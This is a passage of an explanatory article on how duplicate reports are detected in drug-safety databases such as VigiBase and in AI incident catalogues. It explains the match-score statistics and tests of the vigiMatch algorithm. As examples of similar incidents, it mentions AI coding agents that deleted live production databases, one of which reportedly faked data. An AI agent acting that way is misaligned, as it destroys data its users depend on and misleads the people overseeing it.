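# Duplicate detection and similarity matching in drug, device and AI incident reporting

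## How one event becomes several reports, and how computers match them

Duplicate detection is the task of finding records in a database that describe the same thing when nothing in the database links them. Statisticians also call it record linkage or entity resolution, and have used it to count populations, voters and war dead. In safety reporting, the records are accounts of harm, such as a doctor's form about a suspected drug reaction, a patient's own account, or a news article about an AI system that went wrong. Anyone who wants to count the events first has to work out which accounts describe the same event. In a database with millions of accounts, algorithms do most of the searching.

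In November 2018, a traffic camera in the eastern Chinese city of Ningbo captured the face of Dong Mingzhu, chair of the appliance maker Gree, from an advertisement on the side of a bus. The facial recognition system mistook the advertisement for a jaywalker, and her face appeared on a public screen meant to shame offenders. *Incident 36* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists 24 reports under this mistake. The BBC's headline was "Chinese AI caught out by face in bus ad", while The Register's was "AI snaps business titan jaywalking". Only three of the 24 headlines contain Dong's name. One report is a list of ten AI failures of 2018, and another covers her re-election as head of Gree. The entry dates the incident to 6 November in one field and 21 November in another.

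Fewer people witness a drug reaction, but their accounts differ just as much. RxISK's *Do healthcare professionals and patients provide the same kind of information* (2026), a researcher's summary of a Norwegian study, covers 127 pairs of reports in which a patient and a health professional each described the same reaction to a COVID-19 vaccine. The professionals more often wrote about doses, test results and possible causes, while the patients more often mentioned dietary supplements and how the reaction had affected their lives. In 85% of the pairs, at least half of the information in the free text was complementary.

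In drug safety, a "case" is one patient's suspected reaction at a given time. AI incident databases use "incident" for one harmful event or one continuous episode. Several reports can describe the same case or incident, which is fine as long as they are linked. The 24 articles on Ningbo, for example, are useful evidence about one incident, but they would be duplicates if the database listed them as 24 separate incidents.

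### Why the copies arise

Regulators collect reports after a drug goes on sale because clinical trials are too small to reveal very rare reactions and often leave out vulnerable patients (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, 2025). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can respond by changing a drug's label, restricting its use or, rarely, taking it off the market. The AI Incident Database similarly exists to make incidents less likely to recur, and in 2024 it held over 750 incidents based on more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024).

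Collecting reports from many sources produces duplicates, and in drug safety, legal reporting requirements add more. A manufacturer that hears of a reaction from a doctor or patient must report it to the FDA. If the same doctor has also written to the FDA directly, the agency has two reports of one case. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) describes two other causes. Several doctors may each report the same patient, and several companies that sell the same generic drug may each submit the same published case study. Follow-up reports can also create duplicates when a doctor sends new information about a known case and a clerk enters it under a new number.

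Copying between regulators is also a large source of duplicates. Companies that monitor a foreign authority's database may have to forward the reports they find there, even if the receiving authority already has them. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed 2,297 reports that FDA reviewers had gathered for 12 safety reviews, and classed 901 of them as duplicates. Other regulators' databases were the source of 42% of the duplicates but only 11% of the remaining reports. The medical literature was the source of 34% of the duplicates and 11% of the remaining reports. Duplicates are probably more common in these focused reviews than in the FDA's database as a whole.

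*Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes duplication from replication, the deliberate copying of a record for another organisation. Replication is harmless until two copies reach the same database without a link between them. The review also lists more ordinary causes of duplication, such as misspelled names, faulty imports, merged databases and forms with missing patient details. In VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global collection of drug reports, half of the reports from 2000 to 2010 had enough information to check, and about 2.5% of those were duplicates. The rate varied widely between countries, with 15% for Austria and 0.7% for Spain.

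Syndication turns one news story about AI into several reports. Two of the Ningbo reports, one from the American broadcaster NPR and one from a regional station, carry the same headline. Separate catalogues also record the same event. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and the AI Incident Database grouped several news reports of it under one incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that has its own entry for the event, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Adding the two catalogues together would count the event twice.

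### Cutting down the comparisons

A shared identification number would make most of this matching trivial. The Norwegian researchers could find their 127 pairs easily because a 2020 law requires reporters to be identifiable by a personal number. Halbert Dunn, who wrote the first known paper on record linkage in 1946, saw it as a purely logistical matter of putting each person's birth certificate number on all their records. But Binette and Steorts (2020) point out in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* that such numbers often do not exist or cannot be shared because of privacy rules.

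Exact matching, the obvious fallback, works badly. Janiczak and colleagues sorted their 901 duplicates into 237 sets, each describing one case, and compared seven items within each set: age, sex, country, suspected drugs, other drugs, coded reactions and whether the outcome was serious. All seven agreed in only 16% of the sets, so exact matching on them would have left most sets unlinked or only partly linked. Country agreed in 97% of the sets, but coded reactions agreed in only 29%, because different people choose different terms for the same symptoms.

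An algorithm therefore has to tolerate disagreement between reports of the same event, so it compares reports in pairs and weighs their similarities and differences. The number of pairs makes this difficult. A database with N reports contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so VigiBase, which held 44 million reports in January 2026, contained about 970 trillion.

The standard remedy is blocking, in which the algorithm compares only pairs of records that share some basic feature. It dates from the first computerised linkage, in 1959, when Howard Newcombe and colleagues matched 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. There were nearly four billion possible pairs, and their computer could link ten records a minute. They compared only records whose family names had the same phonetic code, so "Ayad" could still be compared with "Ayot". The method found about 98.3% of the true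 matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

Blocking can miss duplicates because it never compares reports in different blocks. The European Medicines Agency first groups reports by country, sex and age. In the FDA sample, ages conflicted in 11% of the duplicate sets even after the reviewers had filled gaps from the free text, so strict blocking on age would have split those sets. If a search finds nothing, the European agency's guideline suggests widening it to include records where the field is blank.

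### The match score

For each pair that survives blocking, the algorithm goes through the fields one at a time and turns each agreement or disagreement into a number. The usual way of doing this comes from Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who in 1969 put Newcombe's method on a firm statistical footing. It needs two probabilities per field. One, called *m*, is the probability that two reports agree on the field if they describe the same event. The other, called *u*, is the probability that they agree if they describe different events. Agreement on the field then adds

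$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{same event})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{different events})}=\log_2\frac{m}{u}$$

to the match score, and disagreement adds $\log_2\frac{1-m}{1-u}$, which is normally negative. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each point doubles the odds that the two reports belong together.

Suppose reports of the same event agree on a field 90% of the time, and unrelated reports agree on it 1% of the time. Agreement on that field adds log₂(0.90/0.01), or about 6.5 points, to a pair's score, and disagreement adds log₂(0.10/0.99), or about −3.3. Agreement changes the score more because unrelated reports agree only 1% of the time, while reports of the same event disagree 10% of the time.

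Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the documentation for a record-linkage program, treats *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. Two unrelated people have the same sex about half the time, so agreement on sex adds at most one point. They have the same date of birth about once in 10,000 times, so agreement on that adds about 13. Rare values within a field also count for more, because two records that share the name Xander are more likely to match than two that share John. vigiMatch, the algorithm that searches VigiBase for duplicates, likewise scores a shared rare drug higher than shared paracetamol.

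The score has to overcome a very low starting point. If 2.5% of VigiBase's 44 million reports were each a surplus copy of one other report, there would be about 1.1 million duplicate pairs among the 970 trillion. The prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at a single field, would be roughly one in a billion. On the logarithmic scale that is −30, so a pair needs about 30 points just to reach even odds. With the fields from the example above, it comes out like this:

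| Fields that agree | Fields that disagree | Match score | Score minus 29.9 | Probability of same event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 26.0 | −3.9 | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 32.5 | 2.6 | 86% |
| 5 | 1 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 37% |
| 6 | 1 | 35.6 | 5.7 | 98% |
| 6 | 0 | 39.0 | 9.1 | 99.8% |

In a database of this size, when two reports match on all four fields, it is nearly always a coincidence, even though the match looks convincing to a human reader. Blocking reduces this problem because pairs that already share a drug are more likely to be duplicates, but the algorithm then can't count the shared drug as evidence again.

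All of this assumes that the fields are independent, which they often aren't. Reports about an infant vaccine will nearly all agree on the patient's age, so a match on both vaccine and age is much weaker evidence than the sum of the two weights suggests. Binette and Steorts cite work from 2019 in which the assumption did little harm when the fields discriminated well, but reduced accuracy when they discriminated poorly. The probabilities in the last column are therefore best read as a ranking. The theoretical error rates have not held up in practice, and staff on the 1990 US census set their cut-offs by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs.

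### Thresholds and the two errors

The threshold is the match score above which the algorithm flags or links a pair. Fellegi and Sunter proposed two thresholds: link the pairs above the upper one, reject those below the lower one, and send those in between to a clerk. They proved that, for any two chosen error rates, this procedure sends the clerk the fewest pairs, provided *m* and *u* are correct. The European Medicines Agency goes further and wants a person to confirm every suspected duplicate.

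A matching algorithm can miss a link, which leaves two reports of one event as separate events, or make a false merge, which joins reports of different events. Recall is the share of true duplicates that the algorithm finds, so missed links lower it. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are true duplicates, so false merges lower it. The first published method for drug reports, described by Norén and colleagues (2005) in *A hit-miss model for duplicate detection in the WHO drug safety database*, had 63% recall and 71% precision. For every 100 true duplicates, it found 63, missed 37, and wrongly flagged about 26 other pairs.

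Raising the threshold reduces false merges but misses more true duplicates. At a threshold of 50% probability, the algorithm links all the pairs in the table that agree on five fields and disagree on none, and about one in seven of those links is a false merge. At 90% it links none of these pairs, which avoids the false merges but misses the roughly six in seven that are true duplicates. Reducing both errors requires better evidence, such as another field or cleaner data.

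The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. In 1968 Benjamin Tepping proposed choosing the action with the lower expected harm. If a false merge does nine times the harm of a missed link, this rule links two reports only when they are more than 90% likely to describe the same event, and the threshold falls to 50% if the two errors are equally harmful. Both errors also distort the statistics that regulators compute from the reports.

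### Matching by meaning

News articles have no field for the patient's age. For free text, including the narrative in a drug report, a language model can convert each text into an embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how similar:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

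The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides this sum by the lists' lengths, so only their direction affects the result. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

Janiczak and colleagues tried this on their FDA narratives. The median similarity was 0.87 for duplicate pairs and 0.48 for random pairs of other reports. A threshold of 0.72 caught 96% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 6% of the non-duplicates. Because duplicates are rare, false alarms can still far outnumber real matches. Among a million unrelated pairs and 100 duplicate pairs, the same threshold would find 96 duplicates and raise 60,000 false alarms.

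Random pairs are also an easy test, since they mostly involve different drugs and different reactions. When the researchers compared only reports from the same safety review, which covered the same drug and the same kind of harm, the median similarity for non-duplicates rose to 0.67. A threshold of 0.76 now caught 92% of the duplicates but also wrongly flagged 30% of the non-duplicates. This comparison is closer to a real system's task after blocking, and text similarity alone is a weak test for it.

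An embedding mostly captures what kind of event a text describes, and many events are of the same kind. Nine months after the Replit failure, another coding agent wiped another company's data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes that agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor. Both stories feature an AI agent, a deleted production database and an upset business. They differ in the company, the product and the date, which take up only a few words in a long article.

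Vaccination produces many similar reports about different patients. If two newborns at one clinic both have a reaction at the injection site, their reports may match on date, reporter, medical history and other drugs. The European Medicines Agency warns that even then, nobody can be certain the reports are duplicates. Reports of the same event can also look different. When a patient and a doctor describe one reaction from different perspectives, as in Norway, their texts may well differ more than the FDA's duplicates do, since many of those probably come from a single original account.

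Embeddings are more useful for finding candidate matches than for deciding on them. To build *RiskNet*, a dataset of AI incidents drawn from news, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrieve the 150 nearest reports to each report by full text and another 150 by a summary of extracted details, such as the people involved, the AI system, the cause and the result. A separate model then judges each candidate pair. The similarity search serves as the blocking step, and the extracted details restore some of the specifics that the full-text comparison blurs.

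### From pairs to groups

An algorithm that compares reports in pairs still has to group them, because an event with 24 reports should end up as one entry. If reports A and B describe the same event, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. But A and C may barely resemble each other, even when each has a high match score with B.

The transitive rule groups reports A and C whenever a chain of links connects them, whatever their own similarity score. This takes little computation and helps group reports that contain little detail, since each needs only one good link. But a single report that covers several incidents can merge them. The list of ten AI failures filed under the Ningbo incident could plausibly match articles about all ten, which would merge ten incidents into one. The risk from ordinary matching errors also grows with the number of reports. Two incidents with 24 reports each have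 576 pairs of reports between them, and one false link would merge the incidents. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false link, the chance of at least one would be 44%.

The complete-link rule requires every report in a group to match every other. The list of ten failures can no longer link the articles that match it, because those articles do not match each other. But a group of ten reports now needs 45 successful matches, and the Ningbo group would need 276. If an algorithm linked each true pair 90% of the time, independently, a group of ten would stay intact less than 1% of the time. Otherwise it would split into smaller groups, each counted as a separate event. Real errors are not independent, so neither calculation is a forecast, but the direction of error is right. With the same scores and threshold, the transitive rule tends to produce false merges and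 the complete-link rule tends to miss links.

One compromise is correlation clustering, which looks for the grouping that keeps the most links inside groups and the most non-links between them. Finding the best grouping takes too much computation for large collections, so programs approximate it.

Once duplicate reports have been grouped, someone has to decide which version of the facts represents the group, since the reports often disagree. In 84% of the FDA's duplicate sets, they conflicted on at least one item. That version could be the earliest report, the most complete one, or a new record assembled from all of them. Janiczak and colleagues knew of no published research comparing these options.

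## VigiBase: an algorithm tested on the World Health Organization's drug reports

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains VigiBase for the World Health Organization. National agencies remove identifying details before sending reports, so the centre has to recognise duplicates mainly from ages, dates, drugs and reactions. It has used its duplicate detection algorithm, vigiMatch, in its search for new drug risks since 2014, according to *vigiMethods*, the centre's short guide to its algorithms. Small errors matter in that search because half of the roughly 600,000 combinations of a drug and a reaction in the database appeared on no more than two reports, according to Norén (2005), *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*.

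Few matching methods in drug safety are well documented publicly. Most of the 25 papers that Kiguba and colleagues reviewed gave no details of the method or how well it worked. vigiMatch's developers, however, have published tests since 2005. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026), the final version of a 2025 preprint, reports the latest tests, including cases where the algorithm went badly wrong.

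### The hit-miss model

vigiMatch grew out of a model that Copas and Hilton published in 1990, which treats every report as an imperfect copy of the facts. In each field, the reporter enters the true value (a hit), enters something unrelated to it (a miss) or leaves a blank. Misses have probability *a* and blanks have probability *b*, which leaves 1 − *a* − *b* for hits. The model assumes that the wrong value in a miss is a random draw from all the values in the database.

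Norén, Orre and colleagues (2007), in *Duplicate detection in adverse drug reaction surveillance*, turned these assumptions into points. Suppose that, among the reports that fill in a field, a share β have a certain value. Two reports that agree on this value earn

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\beta}+\log_2\left(1-\frac{c\,(1-\beta)}{(1-b)^2}\right)$$

points, and two reports that disagree on the field get

$$\log_2\frac{c}{(1-b)^2}$$

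points, which is a negative number. Here *c* = *a*(2 − *a* − 2*b*) is the probability that two reports of one case both fill in the field and at least one of them contains a miss. If either report has a blank, the field adds nothing and costs nothing.

Most of the reward comes from the 1/β term. Each time a value becomes half as common, a match on it earns roughly one more point. The penalty does not contain β at all, so a disagreement costs the same whether the drugs involved are common or rare. Norén and colleagues calculated these points for VigiBase:

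| Field | Match on the most common value | Match on the rarest value | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.68 (female) | 1.22 (male) | −3.22 |
| Country | 1.03 (United States) | 18.45 (Iceland) | −3.80 |
| Outcome | 0.97 (recovered) | 8.19 (unrelated death) | −2.05 |
| Drug | 4.77 (aspirin) | 21.23 | −2.30 |
| Reaction | 2.77 (rash) | 20.14 | −0.68 |

A mismatch on a reaction costs little because true duplicates often disagree there.

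The model suited the centre, which had just 38 groups of known duplicates to learn from. Only *c* requires such examples, and everything else in the model comes from counting values across the whole database.

Norén and colleagues extended the model so that near matches on ages and dates also add points. Two reports with the same full date of onset get about 12 points. Reports with onset dates of 30 December 1999 and 2 January 2000 get about 3, and the model subtracts points only when the dates are more than 107 days apart.

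The algorithm also corrects for drugs and reactions that tend to be reported together, because they violate its assumption that fields are independent. Suppose a drug appears on 1% of all reports, but on half of the reports that list a certain other drug. If two reports share both drugs, the algorithm subtracts log₂(0.50/0.01), or about 5.6 points, from their score.

### A threshold that kept rising

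To choose a threshold, Norén and colleagues needed to know how rare duplicates were. They took a rate of 5% from a study of vaccine reports. In a database of 3 million reports, the chance that a random pair was a duplicate was therefore 0.05 divided by 3 million, or one in 60 million. They then fitted one bell curve to the scores of the known duplicates, which averaged 43, and another to those of 10,000 random pairs, which averaged −18.5. By this calculation, a pair with a score of 37.6 had a 95% chance of being a duplicate, so they used that score as the threshold.

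The threshold is that high in large part because duplicate pairs are rare. If 5% of pairs had been duplicates, rather than 5% of reports, the same formula would have put the threshold at about 16. The exact share of duplicate reports matters less, since the threshold falls only to 36.7 at 10% and rises to 39.6 at 1%.

However, Barrett and colleagues report that the fitted threshold tended to rise over time. Database growth alone would raise it, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of duplicates. Under the 2007 formula, a database nine times as large needs a threshold about three points higher. The centre eventually abandoned the fitted curves and set the threshold at the average score of its known duplicate pairs. This choice was pragmatic, but if the scores are spread evenly around their average, half of the known duplicates fall below the threshold.

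Some reports contain too little information to reach the threshold with any other report. Blank fields add no points and mismatches subtract them, so a report can hardly ever score higher with another report than it does with itself. The centre can therefore score each report against itself and exclude those that fall below the threshold. In the first screen of the whole database, which left out vaccines, this check excluded more than 900,000 of about 3 million reports. vigiMatch flagged a little over 50,000 as suspected duplicates. Norén and colleagues considered the uninformative reports the more serious problem, because the centre can remove a confirmed duplicate but cannot supply missing information.

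### Checks against national records

The first real test used 1,559 reports from Norway, one of the few countries that marked duplicates in its own data. vigiMatch flagged 17 pairs, including 12 of Norway's 19 known duplicates, which gives the 63% recall and 71% precision mentioned earlier. Because 19 is a small sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

The highest-scoring pair in the test was not on the list of known duplicates. The two reports gave ages a year apart and onset dates ten days apart, and none of their reaction terms matched. But they shared six drugs that doctors do not often prescribe together. When the researchers asked, the Norwegian centre confirmed that two doctors at the same hospital had reported the same event. Counting this pair as a duplicate raised the precision to at least 76%.

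Three of the other flagged pairs were definitely not duplicates. They all involved reports from one dentist, who had reported the same reaction to the same drug, with the same onset date, in patients aged 8, 18 and 29. The model considers only two possibilities, that two reports describe the same case or that they are unrelated, and these reports fit neither. Of the seven duplicates that vigiMatch missed, the lowest-scoring ones lacked ages and dates and had few drugs or reactions in common.

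In a larger check, reported in *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports*, Tregunno, Fink and colleagues (2014) applied vigiMatch to VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010. They sent the suspected duplicates to the regulators in the United Kingdom, Denmark and Spain, who compared them with their own, more detailed records.

| | United Kingdom | Denmark | Spain |
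|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected groups reviewed | 100 | 80 | 276 |
| Confirmed or likely duplicates | 86% | 64% | 33% |
| Related, but not duplicates | 11% | 31% | 53% |
| Share of the duplicates that were new to the regulator | 60% | 38% | 89% |
| Review time | 6 hours | 8 hours | 18 hours |

The related reports included different reactions in one patient, different patients of one doctor, and twins. Spain's precision was probably low because its regional centres had already removed many duplicates, which left fewer for vigiMatch to find among the same kinds of similar but distinct reports. Precision therefore depends on the data as well as the algorithm.

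All three regulators already searched for duplicates with fixed rules. The British and Danish rules, for example, flagged reports from doctors and patients if they shared a suspected drug and at least one detail about the patient or the reporter. Many of the duplicates that vigiMatch found were still new to the regulators. Some were pairs that the rules could not catch. More often, the assessors thought, they had judged pairs more accurately because vigiMatch's shorter lists gave them more time for each one. Barrett and colleagues later said more firmly that the regulators' rules had found some of these duplicates, but reviewers overwhelmed by false alarms had misclassified them.

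If that is right, false alarms also cause missed links, because tired or hurried people reject real duplicates. This is plausible, but it rests on the assessors' impressions, and nobody measured how their error rate changed with the length of the list. The comparison between the two methods was also uneven, because the regulators' rules searched national databases while vigiMatch searched VigiBase. The study mostly counted the duplicates vigiMatch added and provides much less evidence about those it missed. In 17% of the British groups, the regulator knew of further duplicates, though only one of these was in VigiBase.

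### 42,933 suspected pairs in one country

The three regulators in the 2014 study were all European. The version of vigiMatch that the centre later used for years performed far worse in some other countries. Barrett and colleagues tested this older version, which they call vigiMatch2017, on reports from two African countries and one European country that they do not name.

The first African country had 19,042 reports in VigiBase, which make about 181 million pairs. The older version flagged 42,933 of these pairs as suspected duplicates, more than two for every report in the country. An analyst who kept only one report from each suspected group would have been left with 13,363 reports, losing 30% of the country's data. A doctor on the research team examined 15 of the flagged pairs, chosen at random, and found no duplicates.

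In the second African country, the older version flagged 1,969 pairs and would have cut 4,363 reports to 3,503. Again, none of the 15 sampled pairs was a duplicate. In the European country, which had 1,004 reports, the older version flagged 30 pairs, and 8 of the 15 sampled were duplicates.

Finding no duplicates in a sample of only 15 pairs is compatible with a true precision of up to about 18%, so the 42,933 pairs could include several thousand real duplicates, though the great majority must be false. The researchers grouped reports by the strict complete-link rule. The transitive rule, which the centre had used in its 2007 screen, would have removed at least as many reports, and possibly more.

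The main cause was that the older version calculated β from the whole of VigiBase. By the formula above, sharing a drug that appears on one in 10,000 reports worldwide adds about 13 points to a pair's score. But if the drug appears on one in ten reports from the pair's own country, the match should add only about 3. Two reports that share three such drugs would score about 30 points too many. The correction for drugs that often appear together would remove some of this excess, but it also relied on global rates.

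An appendix to the preprint by Barrett and colleagues describes one such pair, from a populous African country with relatively few reports. Two patients had the same reaction within a day of each other after taking the same three drugs. One was male and the other female, and their weights differed substantially. The drugs and the reaction were uncommon worldwide, but in that country about one report in six listed the reaction, and one in four listed at least one of the drugs.

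The points for a shared country probably led to more false alarms. In the 2007 table, two reports from Iceland get 18 points for sharing a country, nearly half the threshold, while two American reports get 1. The Icelandic match scores higher because two random reports from VigiBase will rarely both be Icelandic. But reports from one country also tend to list the same drugs, so the algorithm counted much of the same coincidence twice. Barrett and colleagues think the country field may have contributed to the false alarms because it effectively lowered the threshold for countries with few reports.

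Barrett and colleagues also name mass treatment and vaccination campaigns, which produce many similar reports about different patients, as a general cause of false alarms. They do not trace the 42,933 pairs to any particular campaign.

### The 2025 version

The new version, vigiMatch2025, calculates how common each drug and reaction is within the country the reports come from. It uses global rates only when the two reports come from different countries. Two pairs in the appendix illustrate the effect, since the reports in each pair have three drugs and two reactions in common. These matches earn 0.36 points on the new version's scale in the African pair above, and 2.78 in a pair from a large country in the Americas. The penalties for mismatches are still the same everywhere, because there are too few known duplicates to estimate them for each country.

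The researchers dropped the points for a shared country. They also dropped the outcome, since follow-up reports are often sent because the outcome has changed.

The new version uses more of the dates in a report. The older version compared only the date of onset, but a report may also give the dates when the reaction ended and when treatment started and stopped, and the narrative may contain others. The new version searches the narrative for anything in the form of a date. It then represents each report as a list of about 55,000 numbers, one for each day from 1900 to 2050, with a 1 for each date in the report and a 0 for every other day. It blurs each 1 over a seven-day window so that dates close together count as partial matches, and compares the two reports' lists by cosine similarity. It ignores 1 January because some organisations used to enter that date when they knew only the year.

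The way the algorithm combines the evidence has changed as well. The older version added up the points as if most fields were independent. The new one uses a support vector machine, a method that learns from labelled examples how much weight each piece of evidence should get. It looks for the boundary that separates duplicates from non-duplicates by the widest margin, so the hardest examples, close to the boundary, decide where it goes. For a pair with feature values **x**, the model calculates

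$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$$

where **w** contains the learned weights and *b* is a constant that acts as the threshold. (This *b* has nothing to do with the blanks in the hit-miss model.) If the result is positive, the pair is a suspected duplicate. The score is still a simple sum, so a reviewer can see which fields produced it.

The team trained one such model for drugs and another for vaccines, using roughly 1,100 labelled pairs and several million random pairs that were almost certainly not duplicates. Many of the labelled pairs were found by the older vigiMatch or early drafts of the new algorithm. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the training data may therefore favour the kinds of duplicates that such algorithms already find.

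A separate rule rejects any pair whose age, sex and dates, taken together, count against a match, however many drugs and reactions the reports share. The older version had a similar rule, which evidently did not prevent its poor results in Africa. The rule can also cause the new version to miss duplicates. In one pair from the appendix, both narratives describe a 48-year-old man, but one report gives his age as 42 in the age field. The reports share five drugs and three reactions, and the new version would have flagged them without the rule. The older version did find this pair.

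In the African countries, the new version flagged far fewer pairs:

| | African country A | African country B | European country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19,042 | 4,363 | 1,004 |
| Pairs flagged, older version | 42,933 | 1,969 | 30 |
| Pairs flagged, 2025 version | 409 | 137 | 21 |
| Reports left, older version | 13,363 | 3,503 | 976 |
| Reports left, 2025 version | 18,756 | 4,243 | 987 |
| Duplicates among 15 sampled pairs, older version | 0 | 0 | 8 |
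| Duplicates among 15 sampled pairs, 2025 version | 6 | 13 | 6 |

This is a large improvement for both African countries, even with such small samples. In country A, though, most of the sampled pairs were still not duplicates. In the European country, the new version flagged fewer pairs and may have found fewer real duplicates.

Reports from mass programmes, such as those for tuberculosis, also remain a concern. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's user guide for the new version, *Deduplication through vigiMatch*, advises care when excluding suspected duplicates from analyses of these reports. If users exclude suspected duplicates, the software keeps the most complete report from each group, which it now forms by the complete-link rule.

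### Two duplicates in a billion pairs

To measure precision across VigiBase, Barrett and colleagues gave each model random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 as duplicates, and the doctor judged those 100. The false-alarm rates in the last row can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Older version, drugs | 2025 version, drugs | 2025 version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs compared | 22.2 billion | 20.5 billion | 3.2 billion |
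| Duplicates among 100 flagged pairs | 41 | 54 | 92 |
| True duplicates found per billion pairs | 1.85 | 2.63 | 28.75 |
| False alarms per billion pairs | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

A precision of 41% is better than it sounds, because duplicates are so rare. The older version found 1.85 per billion random pairs. If it had wrongly flagged one unrelated pair in a million, which would be an excellent error rate for most purposes, it would have raised 1,000 false alarms for every 1.85 duplicates, and its precision would have been below 0.2%. The 26.9 million drug reports in the study make about 360 trillion pairs, so a full search at that rate would have produced some 360 million false alarms and fewer than 700,000 real duplicate pairs. The older version's actual false-alarm rate was several hundred times lower than one in a million, and more than half of its flags were still wrong.

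The new version is probably more precise on drugs than the older one (54% against 41%), but this test alone doesn't establish it. With 100 pairs each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 31% to 51% for the older version and 44% to 64% for the new one. If the two samples are treated as independent, the interval for the difference is about −1 to 27 percentage points, which includes zero.

The labels are uncertain as well. VigiBase rarely contains enough information to settle whether two reports are duplicates, so the guideline for annotators was to decide "as if you had to place a bet". A second researcher labelled the same pairs, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance would have made the two annotators agree on half of the pairs, a kappa of 0.67 means they agreed on about five pairs in six. The choice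 of annotator could therefore matter about as much as the choice between the two versions. Many of the false alarms were pairs of related reports, such as reports of different reactions in the same patient.

The evidence on recall is stronger. Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain and the Netherlands supplied about 10,800 pairs of duplicate drug reports, and the researchers kept half for the final test. The new version found more of the drug duplicates than the older one in every reference set, with recall ranging from 40% to 86%, compared with 24% to 53% for the older version. The older version's results are roughly what one would expect from a threshold at the average score of known duplicates.

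Most of the British, Spanish and Dutch pairs were identified using a field where senders can enter a case's earlier number. The new version uses this field as evidence, which gives it an unfair advantage on those sets, since few duplicates in VigiBase have such a link. It still beat the older version on every set when the researchers switched this evidence off. The regulators confirmed some of the duplicates with details that VigiBase does not contain, so neither an algorithm nor a person could recognise them all from VigiBase alone.

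### Vaccines

Vaccine reports were already a problem in the 2014 study, where vigiMatch flagged two Spanish reports about 12-year-old girls who had received a hepatitis B vaccine. Both reports listed flushing, headache and skeletal pain that began on 27 October 1998, but the Spanish reviewers classed them as unrelated. The centre later stopped applying the older version to vaccines because it produced so many false alarms of this kind, so there is no older figure to compare with the new version's 92%.

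The separate vaccine model gives less weight to agreement on age and sex, because people who receive the same vaccine tend to be alike in both. It penalises a mismatch on sex much more heavily than the drug model does. Its recall was between 80% and 85%, on fewer than 200 test pairs.

The model still makes some odd mistakes. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues describes two reports about baby girls, one around two months old and the other around four, with onset dates 18 months apart. The model treated the ages as close, as they would be for adults. It flagged the pair because the reports shared four vaccines and 29 reaction terms, most of which were actually test results, even though another 86 terms did not match.

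In another pair, a duplicate that the model missed, the correction for items that go together was too large. The matching vaccines added 7.36 points and the matching reactions 9.95, but the correction subtracted 22.19, so the matches lowered the pair's score overall. A set of matches should never do that, and the researchers attribute the error to an approximation that fails when vaccines and reactions almost always occur together.

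The gap between the vaccine model's 92% precision and the drug model's 54% comes from the data. The vaccine model raised about 2.5 false alarms per billion pairs, roughly the same rate as the drug model, which is an achievement given how alike vaccine reports are. But true duplicates were 11 times as common among the vaccine pairs, because the vaccine collection was much smaller, with 1.8 million reports against 26.9 million. On average, a vaccine report had about as many duplicates as a drug report, but far fewer unrelated reports that could be mistaken for them.

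The collection was small partly because the researchers had left out reports on COVID-19 vaccines, which were very numerous and unusual. These reports made up roughly 7 million of the 36 million in VigiBase at the time, so the 92% precision applies to only about a fifth of all vaccine reports. Adding them would make the vaccine collection about five times as large, and precision would fall to about 70% if the number of duplicates per report and the false-alarm rate per pair stayed the same. It could well fall further, because the COVID-19 campaigns gave a few products to very many people in a short time.

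## The FDA's drug and device databases

The FDA can match drug reports on more detail than VigiBase contains because its safety reviewers have the full narratives. *Increased Confidence in Deduplication of Drug Safety Reports with Natural Language Processing* (Kreimeyer, Dang and colleagues, 2022) describes a six-month trial of an algorithm that uses both these narratives and the structured fields. For medical devices, the reporting rules can produce several records of one event, and a single record may cover many events.

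### From narrative to match score

FDA reviewers need to find duplicates when they investigate a possible new risk. They collect the reports of a particular reaction to a particular drug into a case series, then sort it in a spreadsheet by one field after another. They group the reports that match, read the narratives in each group, and repeat the process with further details if too many duplicates remain.

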